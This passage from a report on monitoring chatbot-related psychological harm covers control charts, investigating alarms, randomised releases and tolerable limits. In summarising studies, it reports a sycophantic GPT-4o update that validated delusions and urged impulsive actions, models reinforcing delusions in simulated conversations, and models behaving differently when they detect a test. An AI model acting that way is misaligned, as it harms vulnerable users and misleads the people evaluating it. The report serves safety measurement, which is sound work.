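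A permanent programme of this kind could chart hospital admissions per user, with hours of use as a rough measure of dose and earlier diagnoses to adjust for risk. Suppose 20,000 of the invented service's users volunteered, and one in 1,000 was admitted to a psychiatric hospital each month. The chart would have the same average (20) and limits as the complaints chart. But hospitals record admissions whether or not chatbots are in the news, so a jump to 60 would be much harder to dismiss as a change in reporting. The chart would still miss people who became ill but weren't admitted.

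Linking medical records to chat logs threatens privacy more than any other remedy. A single leak could expose both a person's diagnosis and their most intimate conversations, which may describe relatives who never agreed to take part. Researchers could keep the linked records inside a hospital's systems and release only monthly totals. They would also need consent, which would leave a gap in the data because people who believe that someone is spying on them are among the least likely to share their chats.

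## Finding out what caused an alarm

Suppose the invented service's classifier flags about 410 users one week instead of the usual 312, and the chart signals. The signal is good evidence that the flagged rate has changed, because a stable rate would almost never produce a count that high. It does not show that the chatbot has harmed anyone, or even that more users are ill. A slight drop in the classifier's specificity would produce about 412 flags, an influx of lonely users about 405, and a doubling of the number of people with signs of psychosis or mania about 424. Even if illness had doubled, the chatbot might not be the cause.

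### An order of investigation

Investigators can check five possible causes in turn: the classifier, the sampling, the mix of users, outside events, and a change to the model or product. The first two checks take little effort, and a fault in the classifier or the sampling would make every later comparison unreliable.

To check the classifier, investigators confirm that nobody has changed its model, instructions or threshold, then run it again on a stored week from before the alarm. If it now flags 412 users in a week when it originally flagged 312, the classifier has changed. If it still flags about 312, it may be making more mistakes on new conversations than on old ones, so clinicians should also read the conversations of a hundred recently flagged users.

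A sampling fault can look like a rise in illness. The service is supposed to pick users at random. Suppose a software change makes it pick messages at random and look up who wrote them, so that heavy users are more likely to enter the sample. If people with signs of psychosis or mania write twice as many messages as other users, the sample will contain about 280 of them instead of 140, and the flagged count will rise to about 424. Investigators could find the fault by comparing the number of messages per user in the sample with the number across the whole service.

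To check whether a change in the mix of users caused the alarm, investigators compare the observed count with the risk-adjusted expected count. They can also calculate the flagged rate among people who joined at least a year ago, which new arrivals cannot have affected. If that rate has also risen, an influx of new users is not the whole explanation, though the departure of healthy long-standing users still might be.

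A new model usually reaches every country within days, so a rise in only one country suggests a local cause, such as a disaster or an exam season. A rise on rival chatbots in the same week would also suggest a cause outside the operator's own product.

To check whether a model or product change caused the alarm, investigators need a dated log of changes, including those to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), the memory feature and the app's design. A matching date is limited evidence because it can easily occur by chance. If the service releases a model every eight weeks, and the chart can date the start of a rise only to within two weeks either way, half of all rises unrelated to a release would still fall within two weeks of one.

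Several causes can also contribute at once. If a change in the mix of users raised the expected count from 312 to 360, it would explain 48 of the 98 extra flags, and investigators would still have to explain the other 50.

An operator can act to protect people before finishing this investigation. If a sharp rise begins just after a release, for example, the operator can restore the old version on the first day. If the rate then falls back, the release is more likely to have been the cause.

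### A rise with several possible causes

Sharma and colleagues faced most of these questions when they looked for changes over time in Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They sampled 563,612 conversations, about 42,857 from each month from October 2024 through October 2025 and fewer from November 2025.

The study measured "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over decisions they should make themselves. It also tracked conditions that might worsen this potential, such as vulnerability or emotional attachment to Claude. The share of conversations rated moderate or severe rose on both measures, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs reached about 1% of rated conversations in August,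 then fell part of the way back.

The researchers used the same classifier and instructions for every month, so a change of classifier cannot explain the rise. However, the classifier may have made different mistakes on conversations with newer models.

The sampling is a bigger problem. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and the kind of person who does so may have changed. For example, as models improve, fewer people may complain about failed tasks, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings even if their number stayed the same. There is some evidence for this, since the share of thumbs up rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025. If the number of thumbs up stayed constant, thumbs down fell by almost half and total ratings by about 13%. If none of the lost ratings came from worrying conversations, the share of worrying conversations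 would have risen by about 15%. Fewer complaints could therefore explain a modest rise but not a doubling.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the topics had changed. The six topics with the highest rates, which included mental health and personal relationships, became more common during the period, while software development became less common. The rate also rose within the high-risk topics, so this shift doesn't fully explain the increase. The check is useful but coarse, because the mix of conversations within a topic can change too. Personal relationships, for example, can include both requests for gift ideas and questions about whether a partner is manipulative.

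In months when mental health conversations were more common, they also had higher rates of disempowerment potential, with a correlation of 0.92. This adds little evidence about the cause, because both figures rose over about 14 months, and two rising series tend to correlate strongly.

Of the conditions that might make disempowerment worse, vulnerability increased most. Users may really have been more distressed, but the researchers thought this unlikely because they did not expect distress across a population to follow a clear trend. Users may have become more willing to disclose distress, or more vulnerable people may have begun rating conversations.

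The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But it unfolded over several months instead of jumping at the release, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that the release alone could not fully explain it. The new models could still have contributed to a gradual rise, because people may take months to start confiding in a chatbot. A new model might also attract different users, who behave differently and give different ratings.

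The researchers declined to attribute the rise to any single cause and thought that several had probably contributed. That was the right conclusion, because they had no comparable group of users who did not have the new models during those months.

A control chart would have been useful mainly for detecting the rise sooner and dating it more precisely. Sharma and colleagues analysed the data retrospectively, whereas a live weekly chart might have signalled in the summer of 2025. The months before June would have supplied about 35 weekly points for a baseline. With roughly 10,000 ratings a week and a rate of, say, 3%, the p-chart's limits would have been about half a percentage point either side of the average, or wider with overdispersion. The weekly points might also have shown whether the rise began before or after the new models arrived.

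The same chart could not have distinguished between the explanations, because the line would rise under each of them. A chart of the number of ratings per thousand conversations would have been more useful, but the researchers sampled equal numbers of ratings from nearly every month, so their data do not show whether people were rating more conversations or fewer. A chart restricted to people who had already rated conversations in 2024 would also have helped, because newcomers could not have affected it.

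### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a much easier case in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, which means that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it even supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates:

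| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended, and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

Several kinds of test had missed the problem. The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI's safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, the small number of people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

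Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". It withdrew the model after release because of signals from early usage, internal observations and user feedback.

The A/B test may have failed because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as an extra training signal. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies, so this signal had probably helped to cause the problem.

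A weekly control chart would have been little help. Suppose a similar update raised the invented service's flagged rate by 20%, starting on a Friday. A week that ran from Monday to Sunday would include three affected days, so the count would rise by only about 9%, to 339 flags, well below the limit of 365. OpenAI also acted before a weekly chart could have plotted that point. A daily chart of sycophantic replies would have been much more sensitive, but only if OpenAI had defined and measured sycophancy beforehand.

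The update was easy to identify as the cause because almost everyone received the new model within two days, and people could see the fault in the replies. OpenAI was less sure which part of the update was responsible. It initially thought that several changes that had looked beneficial on their own might have caused the problem in combination. The account gives no rate of psychological harm before, during or after the update, so it shows that the model behaved badly but not how many people became worse off.

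### Giving every version the same conversations

To separate the effects of a model change from those of a change in users, an operator can give the same test conversations to the old and new versions and compare the replies. If the new replies are worse, a change in users cannot be the reason. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses this approach to measure improvements in ChatGPT's default model between the 15 August and 3 October versions.

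A company can change a model without changing its name, so outsiders need tests that can detect such changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

In a study published in October 2026, Kaplan examined how small a change a fixed test can detect. Kaplan used 30 questions for each of two traits, with six wordings per question, and another AI model classified the replies. One trait was self-interest, assessed for example by whether the model turns down powers it does not need for its task. The other was whether the model accepts being stopped or modified by its operator.

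Before looking for drift, Kaplan measured how much apparent change is noise by comparing two sets of replies from the same unchanged model. The two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 such comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

Kaplan then created real drift by training two small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The smallest change the test had an 80% chance of detecting (80% power) was about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the trait. This minimum is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between versions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

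According to Kaplan, an imperfect judge can still detect change, because any bias that is the same for both versions cancels out. But in Fiedler's exam-question tests, a judge's error rates could differ greatly between models, and in that case the biases would not cancel.

A model's settings can also affect whether a test detects a change. One of Kaplan's models could reason in writing before it answered. After training on 75% harmful data, it seemed unchanged with this reasoning on, but was 30 percentage points worse on self-interest with it off. An operator that tests with long reasoning, then shortens it in the live product to save money, could miss a change that users would notice.

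Kaplan did not test company updates or conversations about delusions, and had no sample of real users' questions. The questions also looked like a test, and some models behave differently when they detect one. A few dozen questions are far too few to measure rare failures. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to distinguish a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

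Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, built a test more closely related to psychological harm. In August 2026 it reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 variants of AI models and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. AI judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Transluce used anonymised data about real conversations from OpenAI and Anthropic to help make the simulated users more realistic.

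The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because every model was tested with the same user profiles, a change in the kinds of people using chatbots cannot explain the difference. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most of the newest models were still too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

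Opus 4 is one of the models whose release coincided with the rise in Anthropic's feedback data. Its high rate of reinforcing delusions makes it a more plausible contributor to that rise, but Transluce's summary does not compare it with the Claude models it replaced. If those models reinforced delusions just as often, replacing them with Opus 4 would not explain the rise.

Simulated users are still stand-ins for real ones, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult cases, so a rate of 36% in the test does not mean that 36% of real conversations go wrong. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer API, because their makers had removed them from the consumer apps, which may have had different safeguards. For models it could test both ways, it found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with sources of help.

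OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark, a shared set of test tasks, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It extends beyond emergencies to matters such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated news brief in Chinese, reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 scoring criteria. Because the benchmark is open, outsiders can repeat the measurement, but companies can also train their models on the test, so an operator that wants to investigate alarms should keep a second set of conversations private.

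Fixed conversations can show that a model's behaviour changed, but not how much of a rise in harm among real users that change explains. Tests on stored conversations can be closer to real use. Anthropic, for example, could take rated conversations from April and July 2025 and have both an older and a newer model write the next reply in each. If both models did worse on the July conversations, the users' messages had probably become harder to answer well. If the newer model did worse on both sets, the model had probably become worse. The method works for only one reply at a time, because a real user's next message would depend on what the chatbot had just written.

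### Comparing versions in the same week

In a randomised release, the operator chooses at random which users get the new version first and measures the flagged rate in both groups during the same week. School holidays, news stories and the mix of users then affect both groups alike, apart from chance differences.

Comparing one week before a release with one week after it may not distinguish the release's effect from ordinary weekly variation. If the underlying weekly rate has a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between two ordinary weeks has a standard deviation of about 7%. A 10% rise would be only 1.4 standard deviations, even if the classifier processed every user's conversations.

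Randomisation still requires a lot of users. Kaplan's factor of 2.8 gives the number needed in each arm for 80% power:

n = 2.8² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the old version's flagged rate and p₂ is the new version's. For the invented service, p₁ is 0.00156, and a 10% rise makes p₂ 0.001716. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.00327 / 0.000156², or about 1.05 million users in each arm.

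| Rise in flagged rate | Rise in true cases, if every extra flag is correct | Users needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4.1 million |
| 10% | 28% | 1.05 million |
| 20% | 56% | 280,000 |
| 36% | 100% | 92,000 |

Because of the false flags, a 10% rise in the number of people with signs of psychosis or mania would raise the flagged rate by only 3.6%. The service would need about 8 million users in each arm to detect that increase.

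The service normally samples 200,000 users a week. If it split that sample equally between the versions and drew different people every week, it would take 10 or 11 weeks to sample a million users on each version. It could finish in one week by running the classifier on ten times as many people. It could also give the new version to fewer people. About 570,000 would be enough to detect a 10% rise if the service ran the classifier on all 20 million of its users.

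Randomisation does not make the classifier equally accurate on both versions. If its specificity were 99.9% for conversations with the old version and 99.884% for those with the new one, the false flags alone would produce a 10% difference. Clinicians should therefore read flagged conversations from both arms, without being told which version wrote the replies.

### Spillover, slow harms and withheld improvements

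Users in the two arms can affect one another (spillover). Someone using the new version may post a prompt that draws the chatbot into a shared delusion, and people using the old version may copy it. If the new version raised the flagged rate by 10% among its users and by 4% among users of the old one, the measured difference would be only about 6%.

The operator can reduce spillover by assigning whole towns to one version, since people talk more to their neighbours. This takes more users because towns differ. If each town had 50,000 users and the towns' underlying rates varied by 10%, each version would need about 1.9 million users, or 38 towns. Assigning by town would also do little to stop a prompt from spreading online.

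Slow harms are harder to detect because a trial may end before they appear. A user might enjoy a flattering chatbot for a month and only later stop seeing friends. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the GPT-4o update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). Sharma and colleagues also warn that gradual habituation could hide accumulating harm, and call for randomised trials and studies that follow users across many conversations.

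In a long trial, some people will stop using the chatbot, and their absence can make a harmful version look safe. If the new version led a quarter of the 700 ill users in an arm of a million users to stop writing, perhaps because they were in hospital, the flagged count would fall by about 9%. The operator should count everyone it originally assigned to each version and try to find out what happened to those who left, for example through surveys.

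A trial also delays the new version for some users, which is hard to justify if that version is safer. Among a million users, about 700 show signs of psychosis or mania each week. If the old version answered 20% of them badly and the new one 7%, keeping those million users on the old version would mean bad answers for about 91 more people each week.

But an operator may be wrong about which version is safer. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update after seemingly favourable tests, and a slower release would have exposed fewer people to it. Doctors generally consider a drug trial acceptable while experts are uncertain which treatment is better. By that standard, an operator should give everyone an obvious improvement at once, such as a working link to a crisis line, and randomise only the changes whose effects are in doubt. The sequential tests used in vaccine monitoring would let the operator check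 the results every week and stop early if one version proved worse.

For harms that appear quickly, a trial may not need to delay the release. If the operator already planned to release a version to a quarter of its 20 million users each week, it could randomly choose the order in which users get it. In the first week, 5 million people would have the new version and 15 million the old one, enough to detect a rise of less than 5% in the flagged rate.

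Dependence might take six months to appear, and a comparison group would have to go without the new version for all that time. The operator should ask for consent first. OpenAI has suggested an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who want to give feedback before a launch, and a long trial could recruit volunteers in a similar way. Assigning the volunteers to versions at random would make the comparison fair, although volunteers may be less vulnerable than other users.

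## Deciding how much harm, or how much change, is tolerable

Suppose a randomised release shows that the invented service's new version raises the flagged rate by 10%. If every extra flag is correct, the weekly sample now includes about 39 more people with signs of psychosis or mania. The operator still has to decide whether that is bad enough to withdraw the version. That decision depends on what people are willing to accept, which cannot be calculated from past rates.

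Two services with identical records could reasonably have different tolerances, for example if one is a companion app for teenagers and the other helps professional programmers. Past data still help show which limits are achievable. A limit that no existing chatbot can meet amounts to a ban, and people should choose it only if they want a ban.

### Three meanings of "tolerance"

In the earlier shaft example, the customer's range of 9.98 to 10.02 millimetres was an engineering specification, which did not depend on what the machine produced.

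A statistical tolerance interval is a range, calculated from a sample, that should contain a stated share of a population. Suppose the factory measures 50 of those shafts and finds an average of 10.01 millimetres and a standard deviation of 0.01. For normally distributed diameters, the interval is:

tolerance interval = average ± k × standard deviation

For 95% confidence that the interval covers at least 99% of all the shafts, k has to be about 3.13, so the interval runs from about 9.98 to 10.04. That interval includes many shafts that the customer would reject. A less precise machine would have a wider interval, although the customer's needs would be the same.

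"Tolerance" can also mean a limit that triggers a review. Crossing it obliges someone to investigate but does not prove that anything is wrong.

The different meanings of "tolerable" are easy to mix up. English hospital regulators compared each trust with a level that Spiegelhalter and colleagues call "just tolerable", which they set two standard deviations above the national average, where the standard deviation measured how much trusts differed from one another. This is sensible for finding trusts that are much worse than the rest, but if every trust had become more dangerous by the same amount, the "tolerable" level would have risen too.

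### Limits in clinical trials

The International Council for Harmonisation publishes the good clinical practice guideline that drug trials follow. The guideline's previous version told the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, to set "quality tolerance limits" before the trial. The current version calls them "acceptable ranges" and keeps the old term as an example, as shown in *Acceptable Ranges and Good Clinical Practice* (2025), a comparison by the industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate.

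The sponsor of a clinical trial might decide, for instance, that no more than 10% of participants should drop out. *Callout Box for QTL Manuscript 1* reproduces the previous version of the guidance, under which sponsors should consider the medical and statistical characteristics of each variable and the trial's statistical design when setting limits. In the current version, the acceptable ranges are limits beyond which participants' safety or the reliability of the results could suffer. Sponsors can use earlier trials to predict how many people will drop out, but they must also judge how many dropouts would make the new trial's results unreliable.

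If a trial goes outside a range, the sponsor has to evaluate whether there is a systemic problem and whether to act, then describe the breach and any remedy in the trial report. A breach does not automatically stop the trial.

A chatbot operator could choose limits in advance, as trial sponsors do, but chatbot users usually lack the other protections that trial participants have if the limits are badly chosen. An ethics committee must approve the trial, participants give informed consent, and some sponsors appoint an independent committee that reviews the safety data and can recommend stopping.

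### Trend reports for medical devices

Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) is closer to a control chart. Manufacturers of medical devices must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies only if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk, and has led or may lead to risks that are unacceptable given the device's intended benefits.

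The manufacturer compares how often incidents occur with the frequency its own technical documents describe as foreseeable. The regulation itself sets no maximum rate. The manufacturer also chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and must specify both in its monitoring plan. After a report, the authorities may make their own assessment and require the manufacturer to take measures.

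Requiring more than statistical significance is wise. On a p-chart of 800 million users, even a 0.27% change in flags would be significant, though hardly anyone would think it worth reporting. For a small manufacturer, even a doubling of the true rate might not produce a significant result. One that expects four incidents a year would have eight or more in about 5% of years by chance.

Under draft guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), when a new kind of incident appears, the manufacturer analyses it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. From then on the incident counts as expected, and the manufacturer quantifies it and watches for an increase. This brings unforeseen harms into the monitoring system, but it also lets a harm become part of the baseline because the manufacturer judged it acceptable.

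The EU is revising the regulation, and the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum* on the proposal expects adoption in the second quarter of 2027.

### What laws on chatbots require

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), became law in October 2025 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

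From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The law sets no limit on this number, and it would be hard to choose one. Suppose a service detects half of the users who express suicidal thoughts and issues 100,000 referrals a year. Improving detection to 80% would make the service safer but raise its referrals to 160,000, which would make its record look worse.

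The law also limits the report to the referral count and descriptions of the operator's protocols, so readers who want to calculate a rate will have to find the number of users elsewhere. A control chart of the count would be useless for decades, since collecting 25 yearly points would take until 2051.

An earlier version of the bill would have produced more informative numbers. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second number is close to a count of bad responses, although a chatbot can have good reasons to ask a distressed person about suicide.

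California enacted SB 1119 in September 2026 to protect children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that it imposes time limits for minors, requires safety plans, and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A single detected threat triggers the alert, so it doesn't depend on a rate. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that operators must assess the likelihood of harm every year and undergo independent audits. Neither account mentions a maximum rate. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the bill amends SB 243's section on protocols but not its section on yearly reports.

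The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives no numerical threshold for significant harm and sets no maximum rate of psychological harm. An operator could therefore comply with the Californian and European rules without deciding at what rate of harm it would intervene.

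### A rate or a number of people?

If 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated, growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion weekly users would raise the number showing these signs from 560,000 to 840,000. A chart of the rate would stay flat, even though 280,000 more people might need help in any given week.

Whether this is a deterioration depends on how the 280,000 became ill. If they were already ill and have only now started using ChatGPT, the growth has not made anyone worse off, and it may have given some of them a useful source of advice. But if the chatbot makes a fixed share of its users ill, growth makes more people ill even though the rate stays constant.

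A limit on absolute numbers, however, would be stricter for large companies than for small ones with the same rate. Suppose a regulator allowed each company no more than 600,000 users showing such signs a week. A company with 1.2 billion users, 840,000 of whom showed signs, would break the limit. Two companies with 600 million users each would comply, even if the same 840,000 people were split evenly between them. A limit on the rate would apply equally to companies of any size, so the rate is the better basis for judging a product. The absolute number is more useful for deciding how many crisis counsellors to arrange and how much to spend on safety. It also affects how fast an operator should respond to a rise, because each week of delay affects more people in a larger service.

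### Distress or bad responses?

A limit on the distress rate would give the operator a bad incentive. If a newspaper recommended the invented service to lonely people and their arrival pushed the rate over the limit, the operator could comply most quickly by closing the accounts of people who seemed unwell.

The operator has much more control over how the chatbot responds to distressed users than over how many there are. A limit on bad responses is also easier to justify to users, because it concerns something the company did. But if distress doubled and the chatbot still answered 5% of distressed users badly, twice as many people would get bad answers while the rate stayed within the limit. The limit could also miss a chatbot that makes people dependent on it through replies that each look harmless. The operator should therefore also chart the rate of distress and investigate when the chart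 signals a change, even if only the bad-response rate has a fixed limit.

Suppose the invented service decides that its chatbot should give bad answers to no more than 5% of users with signs of psychosis or mania. Clinicians read every flagged user's conversations for three months and find 1,456 true cases. If the rate were exactly 5%, about 73 of these people would have received bad answers, and chance would typically move the measured rate by about 0.6 percentage points. What should the service do if the clinicians measure 5.3%?

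English regulators had to decide how far a hospital trust could miss its MRSA target before it counted as failing. East Lancashire Hospitals had 63 cases in the baseline year and received targets of 50, 37 and 24 for later years. The regulator treated a trust as achieving its target if it was within one standard deviation of it, and as failing only if it was more than three away. East Lancashire narrowly missed two of its targets but still counted as achieving them. Spiegelhalter and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that a target should concern the underlying risk to patients, which the number of cases measures imperfectly.

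That is a good reason not to punish a hospital for bad luck, but good luck can also make a service look safer than it is. A chatbot with a measured rate of 4.8% could easily have an underlying rate above the 5% limit. With the regulator's one standard deviation of leeway, the service would pass with a measured rate of up to about 5.6%. If it had to show that it was probably within the limit, its measured rate would have to be about 4.4% or less. The stricter rule seems better for a limit meant to protect people who are seriously ill, and the operator can make it easier to meet by reviewing more conversations.

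### Deriving a threshold for a change

An operator also needs to decide how large a change in the flagged rate should lead to action. It can do this in four steps: choose the smallest change worth acting on, decide how much weight to give false alarms and delayed detection, calculate the threshold, and decide in advance what to do when the chart signals.

The hospital regulators set their CUSUMs to look for results two standard deviations worse than expected. That is a 20% rise in deaths at a hospital where 100 are expected, but a doubling where four are expected. A chatbot operator would do better to start with the number of people affected. The invented service has 20 million users, a hundred times its weekly sample, so a 10% rise in flags could mean 3,900 more people with signs of psychosis or mania each week. Suppose its managers and clinicians agree that such a rise would justify withdrawing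 a version of the chatbot.

Next they need to compare the cost of delay with the cost of a false alarm. If the rise goes undetected for a week, the cost is 3,900 person-weeks of illness, where a person-week is one extra person showing signs for one week. A false alarm takes the safety team away from other work for a week and might lead the service to withdraw a good version. Suppose they judge this to be as bad as 2,000 person-weeks of illness, and expect the chatbot to cause one such rise every two years. The expected loss is then:

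loss per year = 2,000 × false alarms per year + 3,900 × 0.5 × weeks to detect a rise

The table uses Siegmund's approximation for the CUSUM from earlier, with 5% variation between weeks.

| CUSUM threshold | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a 10% rise | Yearly loss from false alarms (person-weeks) | Yearly loss from delay (person-weeks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 flags | 24 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 4,350 | 5,050 | 9,400 |
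| 40 flags | 45 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 2,300 | 6,250 | 8,550 |
| 50 flags | 82 weeks | 3.8 weeks | 1,250 | 7,500 | 8,750 |
| 70 flags | 5 years | 5.1 weeks | 400 | 9,950 | 10,350 |
| 88 flags | 14 years | 6.3 weeks | 150 | 12,200 | 12,350 |

The best threshold is about 40 flags, which gives a false alarm almost every year. The threshold of 88 flags, which matches the false alarm rate of a three-sigma limit, would be best only if one false alarm were as bad as about 31,000 person-weeks of illness. An operator with millions of users should probably accept more false alarms than three-sigma limits give, though those limits are a sensible convention for factories.

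The figure of 2,000 is a moral and practical judgment that nobody can check against data, but the best threshold does not depend on it very strongly. Halving the figure would lower the threshold to about 32 flags, and doubling it would raise the threshold to about 53. The size of the service matters more. If the sampled 200,000 people were its only users and a false alarm were still as bad, the best threshold would be about 120 flags, and a 10% rise would take about eight weeks to detect.

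The calculation also assumes that the operator can end the rise as soon as the chart signals. If half of all rises came from the news or from changes in the mix of users, faster detection would prevent less harm, and the best threshold would again be about 53 flags.

### Fixing the response in advance

An alarm is of little use if people can argue about it indefinitely. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, Mid Staffordshire repeatedly blamed its alerts on data-coding problems, and the investigation did not begin until March 2008, months after the first alerts.

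Most alerts have less serious outcomes, so the response should start small. The regulator received 85 alerts in the year from August 2007 and, after checking them internally, pursued 42 with the hospitals. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan.

The invented service could use two thresholds, as the regulator did. When the CUSUM passes 40 flags, staff stop releasing new versions, run the classifier again on a stored week of conversations, and have clinicians read a hundred flagged users' conversations within three days. If it passes 88, the service restores the last version released before the rise, unless the investigation has already shown that the rise has another cause.

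Under this plan, anyone who thinks the alarm is false has to prove it before the CUSUM passes the higher threshold. Suspecting the classifier would not be enough, since the service can test it in a day. The plan should also name the person who orders the rollback. Otherwise a product manager whose bonus depends on the new version might have to decide whether to withdraw it.

### Can any rate of suicide-related harm be tolerable?

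Many people will object that no rate of suicide-related harm should be called tolerable. A company that writes down an acceptable number of such cases seems to be treating some users as expendable so that it can serve the rest. Families of people who died would be right to find this repugnant.

The usual reply is that an operator that sets no limit still accepts some rate of bad answers. About 14,000 of the invented service's users show signs of psychosis or mania each week. If the chatbot answers 5% of them badly, 700 people get bad answers that week, whether or not a policy permits it. Without a limit, the rate could rise to 10% and nobody would be obliged to act.

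This reply shows that staying silent does not avoid the problem, but not that the service should operate at all. A limit of zero would in practice require the company to close the service or exclude everyone who might be at risk. Exclusion could also hurt people, if the service turned away someone in a crisis instead of referring them to a crisis line.

The objection is stronger when it concerns who benefits. A patient with a medical device usually bears its risks and receives its benefits. With a chatbot, the benefits may go mostly to people who want help with homework or programming, while a much smaller group bears the risk of a worsening delusion. Adding up everyone's benefits could justify almost any harm to that group. A fairer test is whether vulnerable users are better off with the chatbot than without it. Applying this test requires the caused-harm rate, which transcripts cannot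 measure, so the operator has a strong reason to run the trials and linked studies that could.

Device regulation offers a way to use limits and still take the objection seriously. Article 88's statistical test does not apply to serious incidents, which manufacturers have to report individually, however rare they are. As MDCG notes, the rules also require manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. This duty applies even when incidents stay within the threshold.

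A chatbot operator could likewise investigate every death that appears to involve its product, without defining any number of deaths as tolerable. The numerical limit would apply to bad responses. It would be more accurately called an "action limit" than a "tolerable rate", because the operator would have to act if the rate of bad responses exceeded it and keep trying to improve even if the rate did not.

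### Who should set the limit?

The operator knows most about its chatbot and its data, but it pays for investigations and loses money when it withdraws a popular version. It therefore has a reason to prefer a loose limit, and it can loosen the limit without appearing to. It could define "bad response" more narrowly, lengthen the observation period, or choose the limit after seeing the results.

Some choices that look purely technical affect how quickly the chart detects a rise in harm. If the invented service claimed that its flagged rate normally varies by 10% between weeks instead of 5%, it would have to raise the CUSUM threshold from 88 flags to about 190 to keep the same false alarm rate. The average wait to detect a 10% rise would then increase from about six weeks to twelve. Outsiders could not challenge the claim without seeing the weekly data.

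Leaving the choice entirely to a government has its own problems, particularly if a breach brings an automatic penalty. Under an old rating system for English hospitals, Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge lost one of its three stars because the number of its 417 junior doctors who had signed up to new rules on working hours was four short of the target. When a few cases can trigger a large penalty, managers have a strong incentive to improve the count instead of fixing the problem. They have less incentive to do so if a breach leads first to a review.

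An outside body could reasonably set the limit on bad responses and define "bad", with advice from clinicians, people who have had psychosis, and bereaved families. The operator could propose the statistical details, such as the CUSUM threshold, and publish them before monitoring begins, as the hospital regulator did with its MRSA thresholds. The outside body could be modelled on ICH's guideline, under which committees overseeing trial safety should have relevant expertise, managed conflicts of interest and written procedures.

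Someone also has to check that the operator follows its plan. The independent audits under SB 1119 could do this for children's safety, but according to GovBuddy the audit reports will be confidential, and the public will see only a yearly report by the attorney general, starting in 2028. That report would be much more useful if it gave each operator's limit, its measured rate and the number of breaches. Operators should be free to tighten a limit but need the outside body's consent to loosen one.
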